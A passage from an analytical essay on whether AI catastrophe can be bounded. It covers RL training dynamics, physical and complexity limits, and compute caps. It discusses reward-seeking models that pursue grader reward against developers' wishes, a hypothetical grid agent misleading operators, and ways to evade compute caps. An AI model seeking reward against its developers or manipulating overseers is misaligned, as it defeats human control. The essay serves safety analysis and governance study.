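The three theories discussed so far describe how much error a model makes or who wins a contest. A theory of training dynamics is meant to explain why a model ends up with its habits. Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

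Some of these changes are regular. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with eight language models and seven training algorithms. A single simple component of the change in the weights accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This component grew along a nearly straight line, so the researchers could predict the final weights from an early part of the run. Using the predicted weights instead of completing the run made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The prediction concerns a skill that the developer was deliberately rewarding and measuring.

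*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is about unwanted traits. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

A simplified calculation shows how such pressure works. Suppose each round of training reinforces behaviour in proportion to the reward it earns. Then

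odds of the trait after *t* rounds = starting odds × (reward with the trait / reward without it)ᵗ.

If a trait appears in 1% of attempts, and attempts with it earn 0.6 on average while those without it earn 0.5, the trait will appear in about half of all attempts after 25 rounds. This happens even if nobody intends it or notices the trait.

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, even where its developers or users want something else. If a trick works on only one task in a hundred, only 1% of the training reinforces it, whereas all of the training can reinforce reward-seeking.

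There is some evidence that reward-seeking spreads. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used invented documents to teach them that their grader wanted one thing and some other authority wanted another. Apollo Research concluded that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to seek reward, possibly against its developers' intentions. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not refute the original finding, but it suggests that the effect depends on details of the model or the training.

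Apollo Research now puts this work ahead of testing finished models because, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". A theory of training could give developers a warning before they build a dangerous model, and none of the other three theories does this as directly.

Such a theory can follow only the traits that somebody has thought to define, so it does not provide the closed list. Any limits it puts on the unknowns may be too weak to help. In the simplified calculation, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and attempts without the trait earn 0.5, the trait's odds can at most double in each round. But 30 doublings would take a trait from one attempt in a billion to about half of all attempts, and a training run can easily exceed 30 rounds. Even an accurate forecast of how common a trait becomes would not establish how much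 harm it does.

### The physicists' unmeasured reaction rate

Someone could object that this holds AI to a standard the physicists didn't meet. They drew a conclusion without a measurement of the nitrogen reaction, the most important number in their problem, so perhaps AI researchers can also draw one without their most important number.

The objection is correct that a bounding argument does not need the true value. But the physicists had a theory that capped the value at about 2 barns, and their comparison held for anything below 3.2 barns. Within that cap, they could have disagreed a thousandfold about the true value and still agreed that the fire would go out.

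The cap was not completely certain, but the physicists knew how large an error would overturn the comparison, and experimenters could check the cap without risking the atmosphere.

Without an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, whether it can be ruled out depends on which estimate is correct. Engels and colleagues list expert opinions on the chance of losing control of superintelligent AI. Yann LeCun considers it negligible, Dario Amodei has put it at 10–20%, and Geoffrey Hinton thinks it is high enough to make losing control the default outcome. No accepted theory rules out any of these estimates, and nobody can measure the probability directly without taking the risk.

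Under the Elo formula, the Guard needs a lead of about 2,400 points in the game to keep its chance of losing below one in a million. If someone could prove that no Houdini ever rates above some level, engineers could try to build a Guard rated 2,400 points above that level, which would give them a safety margin.

In one counting game, players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then always brings the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21 will win, however intelligent the opponent is. Anyone can check this because the rules allow the opponent only four replies at each turn, but nobody has a comparable list of what a capable AI system might say to a grid operator.

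## Limits that physics and mathematics set on any AI

Nobody can list everything a capable AI might say or do, but a bound that follows from the laws of physics or from a theorem applies however a model works and whatever its training produced. For the grid agent, such a bound would help only if it lay below the level at which the agent could cause a collapse.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

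In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so the number of possible states has halved. The second law of thermodynamics allows this only if disorder rises by at least as much somewhere else, which means that the computer has to give off heat. The minimum for each erased bit is

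energy = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One gigawatt is 10⁹ joules a second, so a data centre with that much power can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

Present hardware is far from Landauer's limit. Suppose an AI chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, and performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A one-gigawatt data centre could then run 500,000 chips, which together would perform 5 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Even if each operation erases 1,000 bits, the data centre would erase 5 × 10²³ bits a second. Landauer's limit would allow about 700,000 times as many erasures with the same electricity.

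Cooling the chips would not reduce the total energy needed, because a refrigerator that releases their heat into a warm room uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. But the limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle avoid most of this energy use, although nobody has built a useful one. The owner can also add a second gigawatt of power. And like caps on training compute, the limit restricts the number of operations but not what a system achieves with them.

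Other physical limits are even looser. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list several, including Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation, which is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter. They concede that it is hard to infer from such limits whether a superintelligent system could, for example, cure ageing.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

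More computing power does not help much in predicting a chaotic system, because small errors grow exponentially. Heninger (2023) works out a simple case in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Three disks of radius *R* stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, at least a distance *L* apart, and a ball bounces between them without losing speed. The player wants to keep the ball between the disks as long as possible.

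Suppose the player knows the ball's path only to within a small sideways error *e*. The ball may then strike the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces in a slightly different direction. The difference in direction is at least *e*/*R* (as an angle in radians), and the reflection doubles it. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the possible paths lie at least 2*L*/*R* × *e* apart. With *R* = 2 centimetres and *L* = 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce:

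error after *N* bounces ≥ 5ᴺ × starting error.

A starting error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

This is a proper bounding argument because each simplification favours the forecaster. For example, Heninger ignores errors in the ball's speed and assumes that the ball always takes the shortest possible path between disks.

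The figure of 12 bounces is less secure than the method behind it. Heninger cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to treat the width of an atom as the best possible precision, but this limit is too strict for a whole steel ball. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre a second, the principle allows its centre to be located to within roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, and an error of that size takes about 22 bounces to outgrow the disk. Measurements ten million times as precise would therefore extend the forecast by only about ten bounces.

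The weather behaves similarly. Heninger and Johnson (2023) note in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, detailed forecasts are less accurate than a guess based on the local historical climate. The length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, whether a person or an AI makes the forecast. The statistics of a chaotic system can remain predictable when its exact course is not, as with climate and weather, but in some systems even the statistics drift unpredictably.

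### Correcting as you go

This argument for safety seems to prove too much. If unpredictable surroundings prevented effective action, they would prevent it for humans too, yet some people are very good at pinball. Heninger raises this objection and answers it by describing how professionals play. They catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. This keeps the ball away from the part of the table where its motion is unpredictable.

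People can also act well in a chaotic system by correcting errors before they grow. Suppose a player could measure the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back on course. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the player would correct it again. An ordinary camera would be accurate enough to do this for a thousand bounces, whereas predicting a thousand bounces in advance would require a starting measurement accurate to about 700 decimal places. Engineers can even hold a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, upright by vibrating its pivot.

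Power grid operators also can't predict a region's demand to the megawatt a month ahead, but they correct imbalances between supply and demand from moment to moment. An agent trying to cause a collapse would have an easier task than the operators, because it wouldn't need to know which district would fail first.

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make people harder to manipulate, because even a superintelligence could not always predict how someone would respond. This might prevent precise, long-term control of a person. It protects the grid's control room much less, because the agent can observe how an operator reacts to one message and adjust the next, and a single bad decision may be enough.

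### Hard problems and easy instances

Mathematics limits what a computer can do even with perfect information. Computer scientists describe a problem's difficulty by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, usually in the worst case. A problem is hard in this sense if every algorithm for it is slow on at least some inputs, but those inputs may be rare or contrived.

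Genewein and colleagues point out that complexity limits are often worst-case bounds, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing. Choosing the cheapest set of power plants to run is an example. With 100 plants there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, and no known algorithm finds the best one quickly in every case. Yet grid operators draw up schedules every day that are close to the cheapest.

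An attacker can settle for an approximation too. To bring down a power grid, the attacker needs only some set of five lines whose loss would do it, not the five whose loss would do the most damage. Finding the most damaging five might require an enormous search, because a network of 1,000 lines contains about 8 trillion sets of five.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. It follows that no checker can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever send a given command. This limits the people who oversee an AI as much as the AI itself, although they may still be able to prove things about a particular program.

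Most of the limits that matter in practice are conjectures. The best known is P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. The only evidence for a conjectured limit may be decades of failed attempts to beat it.

### The hypotheses refuted in October 2026

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps. Researchers had sped up both by small factors, but nobody had lowered the exponents, and under two widely used hypotheses, nobody could.

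In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both conjectures by reducing the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's Claude discovered the central algorithm, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened.

For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent reduces the step count for 3SUM by less than 2%, even if each step takes no longer than before. The count would halve only if the list had about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

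The new algorithm refuted the hypotheses by using methods that earlier proofs did not cover. Mathematicians had proved that 3SUM needs about *n*² steps if an algorithm may only compare simple sums of the numbers, and that APSP needs about *n*³ if it may only add distances and take the smaller one. Those theorems still hold, but the new algorithm turns both problems into counting triangles in a network and counts them by multiplying tables of numbers.

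Many other conjectured limits were disproved at the same time, because limits that depend on one conjecture are no safer than that conjecture. Researchers had shown that a fast algorithm for certain other problems would also yield one for 3SUM or APSP, and had taken this as evidence that those problems were hard too. One was a triangle-counting problem that many regarded as among the most reliably hard in the field. Once Claude found a faster method for a version of it, the same proofs turned that method into faster algorithms for the rest.

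Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Under the hypothesis, the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some constant *c* above zero. The new algorithms need about 2^(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)) steps, which eventually grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every *c* above zero.

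Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's algorithm would be faster than earlier methods on any input that a computer could hold. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated that even after improvements, and in a favourable case, Anthropic's method overtakes the best earlier ones only at about 2⁴²⁰ conditions. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

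The refutation also does not help with some other problems. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) showed in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many of the limits derived from the refuted hypothesis survive, slightly weakened, under a more modest conjecture from 1990, which is older and also unproved.

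AI has also turned conjectured limits into theorems. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, in November 2026. A day later OpenAI proved that the number of operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows as *n*²·²⁵ and no more slowly. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had not expected this result to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

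This theorem applies directly to AI, since language models use most of their computing power for such multiplications. But chips generally use the textbook method, which takes about *n*³ operations. For *n* = 10,000, the proved limit is about a thousand times lower, ignoring constant factors. So even a theorem about the main calculation inside a model doesn't rule out large reductions in the number of operations.

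### The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026

Society relies most heavily on conjectured hardness in cryptography. Suppose the grid's equipment accepts only commands that carry an operator's digital signature, a number that is easy to check but supposedly infeasible to forge without a secret key. Forging has to be hard for almost every key, so worst-case hardness would not be enough. Nobody has proved that forging is this hard for any signature scheme in practical use.

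In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Its designers withdrew it the next day. If a scheme takes 2¹²⁸ steps to break, halving its key strength cuts that to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. According to Willison (2026), finding the attack cost $100,000 in tokens.

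HAWK was not yet in use, but weaknesses found later affect working systems. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers are not affected.

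Ten days earlier, Aaronson had written that he was virtually certain the laboratories were holding back at least one such result. During that time, a power company could not have known whether its own signatures were affected. It could not have learned much from its logs, because a successfully forged signature passes the same check as a real one. Unlike the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a failure of this kind can have immediate consequences, and others may notice it before the victim does.

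### Human beings obey the same limits

These limits share a more basic weakness. Human beings obey every one of them and can still cause catastrophes.

The physicists at Los Alamos built the atomic bomb despite limits on energy, prediction and computation. Their brains ran on about 20 watts each. They could not forecast the weather reliably even for the night of the Trinity test, which they had to delay because of a storm. They had no fast method for every hard mathematical problem, so they used approximations.

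A thousand human brains use about 20 kilowatts, so under Landauer's formula they can erase only about a fifty-thousandth as many bits as a one-gigawatt data centre could. If a thousand determined people could bring down the grid, the point at which catastrophe becomes possible is at most a fifty-thousandth of the upper bound. A safety margin like the bridge engineer's would require this ratio to be above 1.

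Physical limits slow down an AI that starts with only a text window. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to obtain materials, build things and wait for results, as people do. Genewein and colleagues count among the real limits on any superintelligence that some experiments cannot run faster than the physical world does, and that moving matter takes time and energy. These limits offer less protection against the grid agent, because it already controls the switches.

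AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, sets a formal upper bound on intelligence. It considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and plans accordingly. No agent can score higher on average across all computable tasks when simpler tasks count for more. But no computer can run AIXI exactly, and a limit on average performance does not limit ability at a particular task, such as misleading a grid operator.

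### Claims that these limits do rule out

The limits are more useful against extreme claims. Chaos rules out any risk scenario that depends on an AI planning every detail of a year-long campaign in advance, including the weather on the final day. The AI would have to observe and adjust along the way, and each observation is a chance for defenders to notice or interfere.

Energy limits rule out some brute-force attacks. Suppose a 256-bit key protects the grid's control system, and an intruder tries every key, erasing at least one bit per attempt. With one gigawatt at Landauer's limit, the intruder could make about 10³⁷ attempts a year, so trying all of the roughly 10⁷⁷ keys would take some 10⁴⁰ years. This physical limit gives an enormous safety margin, but only against this kind of attack. A reversible or quantum computer would not have to erase a bit per attempt, and a mathematical shortcut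 such as the one found in HAWK would make the search unnecessary.

Claims of instant growth fail for a related reason. In some models of AI progress, better AI speeds up the work of building still better AI. A common version sets the growth rate of the AI's ability, *A*, to *kA*ʳ, where *k* and *r* are constants. When *r* is greater than 1, ability becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this can happen only if the generation time, the time one round of improvement takes, shrinks towards zero.

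Suppose the first generation of AI models takes 100 days and each one after that takes half as long as the last. The times add up to 200 days, so infinitely many generations would fit in before day 200. Now suppose no generation can take less than a day, because engineers need that long to train and test a new model. The first seven generations then take just over 198 days and each later one takes a day, so ability never becomes infinite, however much each generation adds.

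Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects real ability to become infinite, but points out that growth could follow a curve that heads to infinity for many orders of magnitude before something stopped it. In the example, if every generation doubles the AI's ability, that ability still grows a billionfold in the 30 days after the limit takes effect.

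## Limits on the computing power used for training

Physics permits far more computation than any data centre performs, so a tighter limit has to come from people. Several groups of researchers want governments to forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than a fixed number of operations. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model cannot become dangerous without a certain minimum of training compute.
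2. Governments can measure training compute and enforce a cap on it.
3. The cap is well below the minimum.

If all three hold, nobody can train a dangerous model. The safety margin is the ratio of the minimum to the cap. For example, if a dangerous model needs at least 10²⁷ FLOP, a cap of 10²⁴ leaves a margin of 1,000. Governments can choose the cap, but to know the margin they also have to find out the minimum.

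### Evidence for a minimum

No theory, including the scaling laws, gives the minimum, so the first premise rests on experience with existing models. People have used models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP for several years without a catastrophe.

A harmless model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP shows that one method, applied to one set of data, produced nothing dangerous. That is not enough to establish the premise that no method could produce a dangerous model with that much computing power. The equivalent of the physicists' worst-case reaction rate would be the most efficient training method possible, but nobody knows how efficient that is.

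The minimum computing power needed to train a dangerous system could be low, judging by the human brain. A common rough estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over 30 years. The estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and it leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain. Still, it gives no reason to think that 10²⁴ operations are too few to learn how to do great harm.

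The premise also assumes that causing harm takes skill. But the agent that runs the power grid could black out the region with a series of bad commands, and a short program with no training could send the same ones. A cap on training compute therefore would not limit the harm from such commands. It is more relevant to harms that require skill, such as finding a flaw in the control software or writing advice that misleads a competent operator.

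### Caps and legal thresholds

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them cap the computing power used for training, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues set the cap at 10²⁵. Aguirre sets it at 10²⁷, as do Miotti and colleagues, and both proposals would require a licence above 10²⁵. Both also limit how fast a group of chips may compute. At the limit of 10¹⁹ operations a second proposed by Miotti and colleagues, a developer would need about three years to reach 10²⁷, which would give inspectors time to step in.

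The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes the lowest cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need inspectors' approval and could use only approved methods. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

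Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they describe their numbers as guesses. They set the cap low because setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They expect models trained with 2025 methods on less than 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe, and they want to leave some room for those methods to improve. The cap is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its model V3. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as "an available proxy".

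The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the main cap, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using these models, but they may be able to stop anyone from improving them much. Without the separate limit, a developer could keep training a model that already exceeds the main cap.

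The limit would still allow smaller changes to existing models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further examples, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so fine-tuning it would typically take less than 5 × 10²² FLOP, which is half the limit. Inspectors would have to approve the run only if it used more than 10²² FLOP.

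The EU and the US have set compute thresholds rather than fixed limits, so developers may exceed them as long as they fulfil the duties that follow. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

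A rough proxy is easier to defend as a trigger for regulatory duties than as a cap meant to rule out catastrophe. If a dangerous model falls below the EU's threshold, its developer escapes some duties, but regulators can still discover the problem in another way. The safety argument for a cap fails if a dangerous model can be trained below it.

### How fast a margin wears away

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. It comes from better training methods and better data. If the requirement falls by the same factor every year, then

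years until the margin is gone = ln(margin) / ln(yearly factor).

Suppose again that a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ FLOP today. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the margin lasts ln(1,000) / ln(3) = 6.3 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, but 1.7 years if it falls sixtyfold. Researchers have published estimates at both ends of this range.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Margin lasts with a cap of 10²⁴ | Margin lasts with a cap of 10²⁵ |
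|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

A cap of 10²⁷ would have no margin to begin with.

Governments could lower the cap as fast as the requirement falls. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days unless the leading countries agree to keep the change. But a lower cap is harder to enforce. If a cap of 10²⁴ operations were divided by three every year, it would be about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, could perform that many operations in three days. Scher and colleagues expect that, if the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous.

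### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates that nearly agree. They imply that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months, which is roughly a three- to fourfold fall each year.

Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, puts the yearly fall between 2023 and 2025 at 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how the data are averaged. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. That range alone means that the margin under a cap of 10²⁴ could last from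 less than two years to ten years.

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. The best-known threefold estimate covers only pre-training, from 2012 to 2023. Scher's estimate covers later models and includes some of the gains from post-training. Scher also measured catch-up, which is how quickly other developers reach an ability with less compute after one developer has reached it. Catching up is easier than going first because the followers know the goal is possible and can train on the first model's output.

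The data are also thin. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* sorts models by their average score on ten widely used tests. At each of twelve score levels, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slopes ranged from a twofold fall in compute per year, based on two models released five weeks apart, to a 30,000-fold fall, based on six models released over seven months. A commenter objected that the result depended on two models whose developers had used compute wastefully. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew that objection.

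In an even more extreme case described by Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall about 244-million-fold in a year.

Ability is hard to measure too. A test that is too easy or too hard can't distinguish between models, so few tests remain useful for long. To deal with this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests. They scored each model's ability and each test's difficulty on the same scale, so a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Their main method put algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year. But developers may train models to do well on popular tests, in which case the fall in compute needed to reach a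 given score exaggerates the real progress.

### Gains that depend on scale

Most estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model to see how much compute each had saved. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

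Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extended these trends to the scale of models trained in 2023 and estimated a total gain in efficiency of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The switch to transformers accounted for 352-fold of this, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed another 3.7-fold. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

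The experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation. If they are roughly right, much of the measured progress came from training ever larger models, in which a couple of old ideas saved more compute, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. A cap would stop this growth in scale, so the margin might shrink more slowly than the historical rates imply.

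The same finding makes sudden losses of margin more plausible. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at about 10²⁵. Someone who discovered it in a small experiment might think it was a minor improvement, but using it on a large model could eliminate a thousandfold margin at once.

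No historical rate quite fits a world with a cap on training compute. If nobody ever trains the dangerous 10²⁷ FLOP model, nobody can copy from it, so catch-up rates probably overstate the danger. But they apply to any dangerous ability that existing models already have.

### Whether a cap would slow progress

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap on training compute might also slow the discovery of methods that would erode the cap's safety margin. Barnett (2025), also at MIRI, examined how large this effect might be in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of two leading open models had used, and estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one.

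Researchers could have made about half of these innovations even under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. A limit of eight H100 chips would have had a similar effect. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have been about 25,000 times what they needed.

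Barnett counted only successful published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and the later work needed to confirm that a method works in large models. Both omissions make innovation appear to have needed less compute than it did. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount used has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If this continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might then slow progress noticeably.

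Scher and colleagues don't expect a cap to be enough by itself, so their proposed treaty would also ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. They think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That reasoning fails if AI systems can do the research.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations. The result depended mainly on the rate of algorithmic progress, with acceleration in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so the results don't show that progress would accelerate under a compute cap.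 But they suggest that an early error about algorithmic progress could become much larger later.

### Ways around a training cap

A cap on training computation does not include the computation a model uses when it answers, which a developer can increase without changing the training. The model can then work through more intermediate steps, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 1% of its attempts, and a test shows immediately whether an attack works. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

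Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. A gain of that size would reduce a margin of 1,000 to 100. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that if a dangerous result takes an enormous amount of run-time computation, only large data centres can supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those. This safeguard doesn't apply to results that a few chips can produce in a month.

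Distillation is another way around the cap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the small model benefits from compute that doesn't count towards its own total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform almost as well as a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁵.

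Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation does not give anyone abilities beyond what 10²⁵ FLOP can produce. A cap is therefore much stronger if it takes effect before the first dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues' treaty would let people keep using existing models, so it relies on none of those models being able to pass on dangerous abilities through distillation.

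Developers could also split one large training run among many small sites. The treaty allows groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that one such group would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred groups working together with no loss of efficiency would need about a week. The treaty forbids such cooperation, but inspectors would have to detect it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled operator might disguise the traffic.

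The most serious threat to the first premise may be a new approach to AI that needs far less compute. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would fail if such an approach succeeded. They also cite an estimate that, even within the current approach, the transformer alone made training 7.2 times more compute-efficient, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Governments would have plenty of warning if the compute needed kept falling threefold a year, but perhaps almost none if it fell because of a single discovery.

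### What inspectors can check

Training compute is easier to check than most other quantities that might bound the danger, because inspectors can calculate it before training begins and without understanding how the model works.

The most advanced chips are hard to make in secret because their production depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML makes all the machines that print them, TSMC manufactures almost all of them, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Governments could track new chips from the factory to the data centre and halt production if tracking failed.

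Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, because it draws some 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 is much harder to tell from a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container.

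A lower cap therefore gives a larger margin but is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, a developer evading the cap would need about 100,000 chips to reach 10²⁷ FLOP within four months, but only about 100 to reach 10²⁴. It is difficult to hide 100,000 chips, whereas enforcing the low cap depends on finding the container that holds the 100, or on informants who know about it.

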